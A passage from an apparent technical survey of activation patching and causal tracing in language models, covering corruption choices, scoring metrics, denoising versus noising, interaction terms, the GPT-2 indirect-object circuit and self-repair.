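Prompts differ in length, so the fifth token of one has no natural counterpart in another. Meng and colleagues, and later Saynova and colleagues, group tokens by role: the first, middle and last tokens of the subject, the first token after it, further tokens, and the last token of the prompt. In "The Space Needle is in downtown", "The" is the first subject token, "Space" and "Need" are middle subject tokens, and "le" is the last subject token. "Is" is the first token after the subject, "in" is a further token, and "downtown" is the last token of the prompt. The two middle subject tokens share a column, so the map has six columns instead of seven.

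The column for middle tokens shows their average effect. If "Space" and "Need" each had an effect of 2 points, the column would show 2, although restoring both might bring back 4. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* uses one index for all the tokens of a name, so a single patch can cover the whole name, and its entries are not comparable to role averages.

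A related problem arises within a single experiment when the clean and corrupted prompts have different lengths. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* uses prompts in which a date or a sum of money may take more tokens in one than in the other. It aligns the prompts at their shared section headings and matches the positions between headings proportionally. A patch may then replace the state of one word with that of a different word. The whole-layer identity also no longer holds, because the patched row isn't an exact copy of the clean one.

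Averaging over prompts can also lower the peak. Suppose a state's effect is 10 points at layer 14 and 2 at layer 18 for one prompt, and the reverse for another. The average effect is 6 at both layers, but each prompt's largest effect is 10, so the average of the maxima is 10. The average of the maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the averages, because each prompt's largest effect is at least as large as its effect at any given layer.

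This is why, in the 2022 trace, restoring the best state in each prompt gave a higher result than restoring any fixed layer. The best states reached 19.5%, 11 points above the corrupted run. Runs of ten attention outputs show a similar gap, with 19.4% for the best location in each prompt and 16.5% for the best fixed one. Researchers could remove the part of the gap that comes from noise by choosing the layer with half of the noise draws and measuring the effect with the other half.

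A more serious problem is that an average map may not match any of the individual prompts. Suppose one state has a normalised effect of 0.4 and another has 0 in 500 prompts, and the values are swapped in another 500. The average map shows 0.2 for both states, as it would if both had an effect of 0.2 in every prompt. Confidence intervals don't reveal this problem, because the 95% interval around each 0.2 in the mixed sample is only about ±0.012, which makes the map look precise.

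Saynova and colleagues tested this with real prompts, which they grouped by how the model probably reached its answer. In one group it recalled a well-known fact. In another it relied on a surface cue, such as a Japanese-sounding name in a question about citizenship. In the third it guessed, giving an answer that changed when the question was reworded. Only the recall group had a clear peak in the middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token. They then mixed 330 recall prompts with 340 cue-based prompts and 330 guesses. The average map still had the peak, although 67% of the prompts came from groups that lacked it.

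The sorting relied on indirect evidence. For example, Saynova and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to estimate whether the model knew a fact. They also found that the maps changed with the probability of the model's answer. Still, the single-prompt maps carried information about the groups. A small neural network was given the effects over layers at three tokens (the first and last of the subject and the last of the prompt). For GPT-2 XL, it picked the right group out of four about 72% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. The fourth group consisted of ordinary sentences with no fact to complete.

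Circuits for different prompts can differ just as much, even when the task is the same. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) looked, one prompt at a time, for the connections between components that GPT-2 uses to match a verb to a singular or plural subject. The circuits it found for two of the prompts had 712 and 754 connections and shared only 164. On the second prompt, GPT-2 favoured the correct verb form by 0.07 in probability when run with that prompt's own circuit, but favoured the wrong form by 0.22 when run with the first prompt's circuit.

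## How much do the prompts, noise and score change the map?

Two researchers can trace the same fact in the same model and get different maps if they corrupt the prompt differently, use different scores or restore a different number of layers at once. Zhang and Nanda (ICLR 2024) ran the first systematic test of these choices, using models of up to 6 billion parameters and patching only in the denoising direction.

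### Noise against word replacement

For facts, Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of prompts with different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". They used each prompt in turn as the clean prompt and the corrupted one. GPT-2 XL gave the right answer an average probability of 49%. The researchers corrupted the subject either by swapping in the other subject or by adding noise as in the 2022 trace, then restored the MLP outputs of several neighbouring layers at the last subject token.

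With noise, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, close to the original result. With word replacement, the peak hardly stood out. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with replacement across windows of three, five and ten layers, using either probability or logit difference as the score.

The result was reversed when GPT-J did addition and subtraction, where replacing the numbers produced a peak up to four times sharper than noise did. For multiplication, the two methods nearly matched. Researchers therefore can't correct for noise by scaling every map by the same factor.

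Part of the gap for facts may arise because noise removes more information than swapping the prompt does. One pair of prompts is about which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball) and which sport Don Shula played (football). Both were American sportsmen, so an MLP that only adds "sportsman" to the state does the same thing in both runs, and patching it has no effect. Noise also removes the information that Wagner was a sportsman, so restoring the MLP could raise the probability of "baseball". If this is the reason, neither map is wrong, but only the noise map can show MLPs that add information the two subjects share.

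Zhang and Nanda suspected another cause. Noise creates inputs unlike those the model was trained on, so its components may stop working normally. They tested this in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, where the prompt names John, Mary and then John again, and the right answer is "Mary". Three attention heads, known as Name Movers, copy the name they attend to into the answer. The researchers corrupted the second "John" either by adding noise or by replacing it with "Mary", a swap that makes "John" the right answer.

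Over 500 clean prompts, the Name Mover heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. Replacing words preserved this pattern but swapped the roles of the names. With noise, the heads put 0.26 of their attention on "Mary" and 0.21 on "John".

An even split doesn't prove a malfunction, since a working model would also split evenly if it had no information about which name was repeated. A second test is harder to explain this way. The Name Movers depend largely on four S-Inhibition heads, which steer them away from the repeated name. After word replacement, restoring these four heads recovered the whole logit difference (1.04, where 1 is full recovery), but with noise it recovered only about half (0.49). Zhang and Nanda think that noise also reaches the Name Movers by other routes, and they call their evidence tentative.

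Noise also gave one head's effect the wrong sign when the effect was scored by probability or KL divergence. The head appeared to do harm, but earlier work had found that it helps with this task by detecting the repeated name. It is in the first layer, so it receives the noised embeddings directly.

In another task, GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" with a number above 45. When effects were scored by probability, word replacement identified three helpful heads and noise identified seven, with two in common. Zhang and Nanda describe the two sets as mostly disjoint, but when effects were scored by logit difference, three of the five helpful heads were the same.

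### The comparison in newer models

More recent work supports the suspicion that models process noise as something abnormal. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) added noise to the states at one sentence of a text. All eight models they tested, with 8 to 36 billion parameters, easily identified the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. They also ruled out the explanation that the models were simply detecting a lower probability for the noised sentences.

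Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, using their 8-billion-parameter model with the Latin-phrase backdoor described earlier. They replaced the phrase's embeddings with either noise or the embeddings of common English words such as "the" and "of", on 30 prompts with five random draws each. They then restored the clean state at the last token.

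At layers 7, 15 and 31, corrupting with noise and with common words gave results within about 3 percentage points of each other. At layer 3, the restored state recovered 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with common words. The model is still assembling the phrase at that depth, so the heads in the next few layers need usable input from the earlier tokens, and noise removes it. In 6 of 10 test cases, noise made the model produce repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags instead of English. Noise lowered the recovery figure at layer 3, although Kulumba and colleagues warn that it inflates such figures. On a map, noise would make the phrase seem to reach the last token later than common words would.

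Some traces of newer models use only noise as the corruption. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* traced 17 models this way. In GPT and Llama models, the early MLPs had the largest effects at the last subject token, but in Qwen and DeepSeek models the early attention blocks did. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also used noise, on a larger Qwen model, and found that MLPs had the largest effects, followed by attention. Repeating both traces with word replacement would help show whether the Qwen results differ because of the models or the corruption.

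Word replacement doesn't guarantee normal states either, because the patched run mixes activations from two prompts, even though both are ordinary text. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose that two numbers in a state always lie within a circle of radius r. The points (r, 0) and (0, r) are both allowed, but taking one number from each can give (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and outside the circle. The researchers also measured abnormal states in three other common kinds of intervention. Abnormal states are harmless if later layers ignore the abnormal part, but they can also activate pathways that ordinary inputs don't.

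### The case for noise

Zhang and Nanda recommend word replacement wherever possible. They would consider noise when no comparable word exists or when the replacement has a different number of tokens.

Mismatched prompt lengths are a common problem. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies how models cope with text that has replaced, misspelled, missing or extra words. Missing and extra words shift all the later positions, so the researchers patched only examples with replaced or misspelled words, and only when the length stayed the same. *CRAFT* (2026), a study of medical models that take both images and text, restricts patching to the eight tokens nearest the answer because its prompts can differ in length. Patching the whole sequence gave less consistent results.

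Noise needs no partner prompt, so it avoids mismatched lengths and makes large samples much easier to collect. Zhang and Nanda's set has 145 prompt pairs, while CounterFact, one of the two datasets they drew on, has more than 20,000 facts.

However, the noise has to be strong enough. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with noise only slightly weaker than the level used in 2022, the model can still give the right answer. The total effect is then close to zero, and there is nothing to restore.

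### Which words to corrupt

The indirect-object prompt contains three names, and a researcher can corrupt any of them. Heimersheim and Nanda list what different replacements trace:

| Names in the prompt | What the map traces |
|---|---|
| John, Mary, John (clean) | – |
| John, Mary, Mary | The identity and position of the right answer |
| Alice, Bob, Alice | Where the model represents the names themselves |
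| Alice, Bob, Charlie | All the components relevant to the task |

When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second "John", they found at most one of the three Name Movers, whichever corruption and score they used. They counted a head as found if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average. When they corrupted the first two names instead, five of the six combinations of corruption and score found all three Name Movers, but none found any S-Inhibition head. The sixth combination, word replacement scored by probability, found one Name Mover.

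These results fit what the heads do. Replacing the second "John" changes which name is repeated, which is the information the S-Inhibition heads pass on. Replacing the first two names changes the words that the Name Movers copy. Running only one of these experiments would produce a plausible map that misses half of the mechanism.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a similar dependence in the noising direction. One of the heads that help detect repetition ranked second out of 144 when the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names, but that head and three others of its type fell out of the top 26 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names. This is probably because a swapped prompt still repeats a name, so these heads behave similarly in both runs.

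### Probability, logit difference and KL divergence

Zhang and Nanda also restored MLP outputs in windows of five layers at every token of the factual prompts. They summed the effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Word replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
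| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With word replacement, the last subject token dominates when the score is probability but is only slightly ahead when the score is logit difference. With noise and logit difference, the middle tokens have a larger total than the last subject token. The last subject token's prominence in the 2022 results, which used probability, therefore depends partly on the choice of score.

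This can happen because the softmax is nonlinear. With only two possible answers, raising the logit difference from −6 to −4 adds about 1.6 percentage points to the probability of the right answer, while raising it from −1 to 1 adds 46. A small effect on the logit difference at one token may therefore barely show in a probability map, while a somewhat larger effect at another token dominates it. In a GPT-2 medium example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a modest increase in the logit difference around layer 17 appears as a sudden jump in probability. The rank of the right answer is a cruder score still, since it changes only when the answer moves past another token.

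Some scores exaggerate peaks further. In their 2023 study of arithmetic, Stolfo and colleagues used a score that includes the rise in probability divided by the probability in the corrupted run. A rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as 9, but a rise from 10% to 20% counts as 1. Word replacement usually leaves the right answer with a tiny probability. Zhang and Nanda got an extremely sharp peak with this score, which they attribute to the small denominator.

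Measuring effects by probability can also hide components that work against the right answer, such as the two harmful heads in GPT-2 small mentioned earlier. With the second "John" replaced, the original answer "Mary" has an average probability of 0.03 in the corrupted run. Patching can't reduce a probability below zero, so no head can have an average effect below −0.03. The average effect across all heads was 0.003, with a standard deviation of 0.015, and a harmful head had to score below −0.027 to be detected. One of the two scored −0.022, so the researchers missed it, although it stood out when they measured effects by logit difference.

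With noise, the probability of "Mary" was 0.13, which left more room for harmful heads to lower it, and the two harmful heads both stood out when effects were measured by probability. When the researchers instead replaced all three names with unrelated ones, the probability of "Mary" fell to 0.0005, and the two heads stood out only in the logit difference.

Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference, partly because it is unaffected by anything that raises the logits of both names equally. However, it can rise because the wrong answer has become less likely. The corrupted model usually favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model can look helpful. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two answers separately. Adding noise doesn't provide a wrong answer for comparison, so Zhang and Nanda took one from the paired prompt.

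KL divergence avoids the choice of answers by comparing whole probability distributions. The patching effect is the amount by which the patch brings the output closer to that of the clean run:

effect = KL(clean, corrupted) − KL(clean, patched)

KL divergence has the drawback of also counting changes unrelated to the task. In the indirect-object experiment with the second "John" replaced, KL divergence and the logit difference identified the same seven heads. *Weight Patching* (2026) found nearly identical maps of Llama-3.1-8B when it scored patches by KL divergence and by how closely an internal vector matched a reference. That comparison was visual, covered one task, and did not include the probability of a single answer, the score that caused most of the problems in GPT-2.

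### Joint patching against summed single-layer effects

Zhang and Nanda also tested whether the effect of restoring several MLP outputs together, as in the 2022 trace, is just the sum of their small separate effects. They restored each MLP separately at the last subject token, summed the effects over neighbouring layers, and compared the sums with the effect of restoring the same layers together. With noise as the corruption and probability as the score, as in the original trace, the joint peak was 1.40 times the summed peak for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. With other combinations of corruption and score, the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher than the summed peak. The single-layer map had only a weak peak, at layer 15.

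Restoring several adjacent MLP layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of the effects of restoring each one alone. One proposed cause is that corrupted information still enters from the layers that aren't restored. When a researcher restores only the MLP at layer 15, the MLP at layer 16 still computes its output from a partly corrupted state and adds it to the residual stream. Restoring both prevents this within the window. Another proposed cause is that several layers together perform a step that none of them can perform alone. When the score is a probability, the softmax probably contributes too, since two small changes to the logits can together reach the steep part of the curve.

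Other researchers have been similarly cautious about windows. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) found only marginal effects from single layers and switched to 2 × 2 blocks, but avoided larger ones because they might inflate the map. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026), which traces how models read values from bar charts, restores states in windows of two and four layers. It treats each window as a new experiment and doesn't take a larger effect as evidence that every layer in the window does the same thing.

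Joint effects can also fall far short of the sum of the individual effects. *Accordion* (2026) removed groups of layers from a model that passes its input through some layers twice. Removing six or nine consecutive layers together had only 0.16 to 0.27 times the summed effect of removing each one alone. For two sets of six spaced-out layers, the ratios were 0.84 and 0.93. The consecutive and spaced-out sets contained different layers, so spacing may not explain the difference. Pairs of neighbouring layers also varied, with a ratio of 0.97 for layers 9 and 10 but 0.47 for layers 10 and 11.

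Zhang and Nanda recommend starting with single layers and using windows only if the effects are small. Printing the single-layer map beside the windowed one would show how much of a peak comes from joint patching.

### Variation across samples and settings

A map can also change when only the sample of prompts changes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, first released in 2025. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on identifying indirect objects, matching verbs to nouns, and the year task described above. They scored the connections between components instead of scoring states, and kept the most important connections as a circuit.

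In GPT-2 small, the exact patching effect of a typical connection varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. Gradient-based estimates of the same effects varied more, often with a standard deviation larger than the mean.

The researchers used such estimates to find whole circuits, and repeated the search on 100 random resamples of each dataset. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.561, which means two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. The average was 0.790 for new datasets from the same source and 0.799 for paraphrased prompts, but the paraphrasing test left out the verb task, so the averages don't cover the same experiments.

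Much of this instability may come from the final selection of connections. If a connection's effect has a standard deviation of half its mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5% of the mean. That is precise enough for a heat map, but connections close to the cut-off can still drop in or out of the circuit. Méloux and colleagues mention borderline connections as a possible explanation.

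Changes of method had larger effects. For the instruction-tuned Llama model, the study switched from a sum to a median when combining scores over prompts, and from average activations to those of a corrupted prompt as replacements. On the year task, the circuits found before and after these changes had a Jaccard index of 0.086. The first had 28 connections and the second had 10, and they shared only three. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the index would have been only 0.36.

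They also varied the noise strength in GPT-2 small from 0.01 to 5 and found that the circuit changed with it. Agreement between circuits was most erratic at a strength of around 0.2. They recommend testing several strengths, resampling the prompts at least 100 times, and treating an average Jaccard index of 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable.

Resampling the pairs can also show which claims a map supports. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) patched the same prompts with activations from three different sets of partner prompts. The same effects were statistically significant with all three sets. But the effect at layer 45 was about equal to the effect at layer 42 with two of the sets, and well below it with the third, so the study reports that the effects exist and does not name a peak layer.

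## Why can restoring a state and removing it give different answers?

In the Eiffel Tower example, one state had a denoising effect of 4 and a noising effect of 2. The two effects can differ because denoising restores the state in a corrupted run, while noising corrupts it in a clean run. A state can even account for all of the total effect in one map and have zero effect in the other.

### AND, OR and sums

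We can show this by changing the output of the three-token network traced by hand earlier. After layer 1, tokens 1 and 3 both hold 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. Suppose the score Y now depends only on these two states. If Y is their product, it is 1 only when both states are 1, so the network computes AND. If Y is the larger of the two, it is 1 when at least one state is 1, so the network computes OR.

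Under AND, restoring token 1 in the corrupted run gives Y = 1 × 0 = 0, and restoring token 3 gives Y = 0 × 1 = 0, so neither state has a denoising effect. But corrupting either one in the clean run lowers Y from 1 to 0. Under OR, restoring either state raises Y to 1, while corrupting either one leaves Y at 1 because the other state is still clean.

| Y | Denoising effects (tokens 1, 3) | Noising effects (tokens 1, 3) |
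|---|---|---|
| Product (AND) | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Maximum (OR) | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Sum | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Heimersheim and Nanda say that denoising (restoring a state) tests whether the state is sufficient, and noising (removing it) tests whether it is necessary. If the output requires both of two states (AND), each is necessary but not sufficient, while if either state is enough (OR), each is sufficient but not necessary. In both cases the output depends only on these two states, yet one of the two maps shows zero for each of them, so a zero in one map is weak evidence that a state is irrelevant. A restored state is also sufficient only in combination with everything the corrupted prompt shares with the clean one.

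In their example, a hypothetical circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron one layer up raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words. Denoising finds only the neuron, because restoring the head's output still leaves the neuron without "Peace". When a model combines several pieces of information, a denoising map may therefore show only where they are already combined.

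Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, propose using the disagreement to classify connections between components. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find have effects that add up. This works only if the two searches are equally strict. If noising used a lower threshold, for instance, some additive connections would look like parts of AND gates. Chen and colleagues note that most methods for finding circuits use noising, which can miss parts of OR gates.

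Averaging the two effects discards this information. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* ranks components by the mean of their denoising and noising scores over 71 pairs of prompts. The attention blocks in layers 21 and 24 had much higher noising scores than denoising scores, which the study interprets as a sign that they are more necessary than sufficient. In the toy networks, after division by the total effect, every state has a mean of 0.5 under AND, OR and the sum, so the mean cannot distinguish the three.

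### The interaction term

The gap between the two effects has a simple formula:

interaction = noising effect − denoising effect

= [Y(clean) − Y(noised)] − [Y(denoised) − Y(corrupted)]

= Y(clean) − Y(denoised) − Y(noised) + Y(corrupted)

The interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 for AND, 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for OR, and 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0 for the sum. In the Eiffel Tower example it is 4 − 1 − 2 − 3 = −2. A positive interaction means that the state has a larger effect when the rest of the model is clean than when it is corrupted, and a negative one means the opposite. Every entry uses the same clean and corrupted runs, so a map of interactions needs two patched runs per entry instead of one.

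A state's noising effect equals the total effect minus the effect of restoring every other state in its row. Corrupting token 1's state in the clean run leaves the rest of the row clean. Restoring every state in the row except token 1's in the corrupted run produces exactly the same row, and so the same output. Under OR, restoring token 3 alone recovers the total effect, so token 1's noising effect is zero.

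Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive the same relation from the theory of mediation. They call the noising effect the "natural indirect effect", a name that other papers give to the denoising effect. They also split the total effect into the effect of restoring the component alone, the effect of restoring everything else, and the interaction. For AND, these are 0, 0 and 1, so the whole effect is interaction. For OR, they are 1, 1 and −1.

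### What makes the interaction large

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a limit on the size of the interaction for an attention head or MLP:

|interaction| ≤ (change in the component's output) × (change in the rest of the state) × (curvature)

The first two factors are distances between clean and corrupted vectors. "The rest of the state" means everything the component's output is added to, such as the state from the layer below. Curvature measures how quickly the slope of Y changes as the state moves. It is the largest second derivative in any direction over the region between the states in the four runs. If the later layers respond linearly across that region, the curvature is zero and noising and denoising agree, however far apart the prompts are.

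The AND network reaches this limit exactly. Both changes are 1, the curvature of a product is 1, and the interaction is 1. (The maximum has a kink, where the second derivative does not exist, so the formula does not cover the OR network.)

Halving both changes cuts the limit to a quarter, while the patching effects typically fall by only about half. Noising and denoising should therefore agree better when the clean and corrupted prompts are similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this by ranking all of a model's attention heads by each effect and computing the rank correlation, which is 1 when the two orders are the same and 0 when they are unrelated.

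| Model | Task | Corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Subject-verb agreement | One word changes between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| GPT-2 small | Indirect object | The two names swap | 0.919 |
| GPT-2 small | Year of a war's end | A different starting year | 0.513 |
| GPT-2 small | Indirect object | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| GPT-2 medium | Indirect object | Three unrelated names | 0.15 |
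| GPT-2 XL | Year of a war's end | A different starting year | 0.10 |

These correlations give the order of unimportant heads as much weight as the order of important ones, and most heads have effects close to zero. The correlation could therefore be low even if both methods agreed on the few heads that matter. For the indirect-object task, the values for individual heads show that the methods disagree on those heads too.

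Benchmarks with known answers may not reveal this disagreement. Some use Tracr, a tool that compiles a hand-written program into the weights of a transformer. Of 129 such models, 99 had no measurable interaction anywhere, because Tracr gives each variable in the program its own part of the state. A patching method can therefore do well on these models whether it restores a state or removes it, and still give conflicting answers on a trained model.

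### The indirect-object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) identified a circuit of 26 heads that GPT-2 small uses to continue sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Across 100,000 such sentences, the model ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The researchers worked backwards from the output, at each step looking for heads that influenced those already found. With all the other heads switched off, the circuit reaches 87% of the full model's logit difference.

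The circuit finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice and outputs the other. At the second "John", three duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write its position into the state. Four induction heads produce the same signal in two steps. Two previous-token heads first write into the state of the word after the first "John" that "John" came before it, and the induction heads then attend to that word. At the last token of the prompt, four S-Inhibition heads read the signal and shift the attention of the three Name Movers towards "Mary".

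The two harmful heads mentioned earlier, called Negative Name Movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to, while the Name Movers raise it. Wang and colleagues speculate that the negative heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

Wang and colleagues found the last eight heads while checking for missing parts. They removed all three Name Movers together by replacing their outputs with averages over prompts with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads now wrote the right name. They selected the eight heads with the most direct influence after the removal and called them Backup Name Movers. Four of these resemble the Name Movers in the intact model. The other four behave differently, and one attends mainly to the repeated name and copies it.

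This led Wang and colleagues to a stricter test for circuits. Suppose a model has two identical circuits joined by OR, so that either one is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour. A researcher who finds only one could mistake it for the complete explanation. Wang and colleagues therefore require the circuit and the full model to behave alike after any set of the circuit's heads is removed from both. Their own circuit passed for random sets and for whole groups of heads, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model, or 87% of the original logit difference.

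### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads come from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues found similar self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for it, although it may still contribute in GPT-2.

McGrath and colleagues ran the model on 1,209 factual prompts and replaced the output of one layer at a time with its output on other prompts. They measured how much each later layer then added to the logit of the model's original top answer. When they replaced an attention layer's output, a later attention layer often added more than before, which they named the hydra effect. Late MLPs, which push the top answer's logit down in the intact model, also did so less once the attention layer no longer pushed it up. In the middle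 layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

When a component is removed, the rest of the model can partly compensate. A noising map shows only the loss that remains, so it understates what the component does in the intact model. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the remaining 30% of the effect is usually still visible. But McGrath and colleagues warn that the model may compensate best for the more important components, in which case the map would also rank components incorrectly.

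Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates, which denoising can find. This works when both heads write the answer in the clean run, but not when the backup is inactive until the main head fails, because the backup's clean output then contains nothing that would help the corrupted run. The restoration and removal maps would both show such a head as irrelevant.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a dormant backup head and a useless head can have the same activations, the same gradients and the same effect when removed from the intact model, so no score based on these quantities can separate them. The difference appears only after the main heads are removed. In GPT-2 small, removing the three Name Movers lowered the logit difference of 2.57 by only 0.28. Removing them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the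 sum of those heads' separate effects.

Their method measures the effect of removing each head with and without the Name Movers present, and ranks heads by how much the effect grows when the Name Movers are gone. A randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score taken from the intact model. When the researchers instead started by removing other sets of three heads, whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance. The method therefore requires knowing the main heads before looking for their backups.

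### How each ranking fails

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every head in the circuit, using 1,000 pairs of prompts and three unrelated names for the corruption. The table gives the average change in logit difference for one or two heads from most of the groups. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, counting from 0.

| Head | Group | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
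| L9H9 | Name Mover | 2.58 | 0.29 | −2.28 |
| L9H6 | Name Mover | 1.09 | −0.47 | −1.56 |
| L10H10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.48 | 0.11 | −0.37 |
| L8H6 | S-Inhibition | −0.02 | 1.21 | 1.24 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.02 | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| L4H11 | Previous-token | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| L10H7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.61 | −1.25 | 0.37 |

Noising underestimates the importance of the heads that write the answer. L9H9 ranks first of 144 heads by denoising but twelfth by noising. L9H6 falls from second to 142nd, and corrupting it improves the model's performance on average. The four backup heads that resemble Name Movers fall from ranks 4–12 to 15–128.

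Denoising misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name. The top 26 heads by noising include all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, but the top 26 by denoising include only one of them, L5H5, in 19th place. The corrupted prompt might read "Alice and Bob went to the shop, and Charlie gave a drink to". Restoring L5H5 brings back a signal to ignore the first name, but the prompt contains no "Mary" for the Name Movers to copy, so the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" hardly changes. Restoring L9H9 works because its clean output already contains "Mary".

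Swapping the names instead of replacing them with unrelated ones brings the two rankings close together, but noising then misses the induction heads too. Noising detected these heads with unrelated names because their interaction was large.

The averages are precise, but the effects vary widely between prompts. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across prompts is larger than its average. These heads could therefore rank quite differently in a map of a single prompt.

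The sign of the interaction is also a poor guide to what a head does, since the S-Inhibition heads and the Negative Name Movers both have mostly positive interactions. The S-Inhibition heads depend on the heads that detect repetition. In all 36 pairs of an S-Inhibition head and a repetition-detecting head, corrupting one reduced the effect of the other, as in an AND gate. The harm done by the Negative Name Movers depends on other heads working well, and corrupting L8H6 cut the harm of both by about half. Telling these cases apart takes experiments on pairs of heads.

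### Backups and counterweights

Experiments on groups of heads also suggest that the name "backup" may not fit some of the heads it is used for. If L10H10 stood in for the Name Movers, noising it should have a larger effect once they are removed. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the effect hardly changed, and the same was true of two of the other three backups that resemble Name Movers. The effect did change for other heads, rising from 0.05 to 0.31 for L10H2 and from −0.36 to 0.24 for L11H2, which harms the intact model.

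The largest reported change was in the Negative Name Mover L10H7, which is outside the backup group. It went from −1.25 to 0.27, a shift of about 1.5, while the shifts of all eight backup heads add up to about 1.1. Much of the apparent repair may therefore come from L10H7 no longer suppressing the answer, with less coming from backup heads that start to promote it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works this way. They propose that some components, which they call counterweights, always push against the answer in proportion to the strength of the signal that supports it. Removing the signal therefore shrinks the opposing push, which looks like a response to the damage even though the components are doing what they always do.

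Removing a component completely cannot distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on, since both help the damaged model. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal in steps. A backup's contribution should stay flat until the signal falls below some level, while a counterweight's should change linearly with the signal. They tested this in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried about half of the total effect. They moved these neurons from their values on a true statement towards their values on a false one, or the reverse, and measured the contribution of units in later layers. Of 81 units, 68 responded reliably, 52 as counterweights and 16 as relays that pass the signal on. Straight lines fitted to three steps predicted the results at steps in between fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of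 the variation depending on the model.

In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten heads the experiment could test followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. The other three may work by a different mechanism. The ratio of 52 to 16 may also not hold for other units, because the researchers chose units that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false".

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) suggests that both processes can occur in one model. It removed, one after another, ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from the prompt. By the tenth removal, the heads that normally suppress the answer had almost stopped doing so, and the net contribution of the backup heads had increased.

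### What patching one site at a time leaves open

The interaction of a single head describes how its effect depends on the rest of the model as a whole. Explaining a circuit usually requires something more specific, such as whether a head would have the same effect if one particular head further down were changed. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) works out when ordinary patching can determine this.

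Suppose that head A feeds head B, and that a single number describes the output of each, a and b. In the simplest case the connection is a straight line, b = ma + c. If we patch A and let B recompute, a and b move together along that line. If we patch B, A stays at its clean value a₀. Patching one head at a time therefore only ever produces points on two lines. Now take any formula that predicts the score from a and b, and add a multiple of

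(a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

The first bracket is zero when we patch only B, and the second is zero when we patch only A. The old and new formulas therefore agree on every single-head experiment, whatever replacement values we try. They differ when we patch both heads at once, so that experiment shows whether B's effect depends on A.

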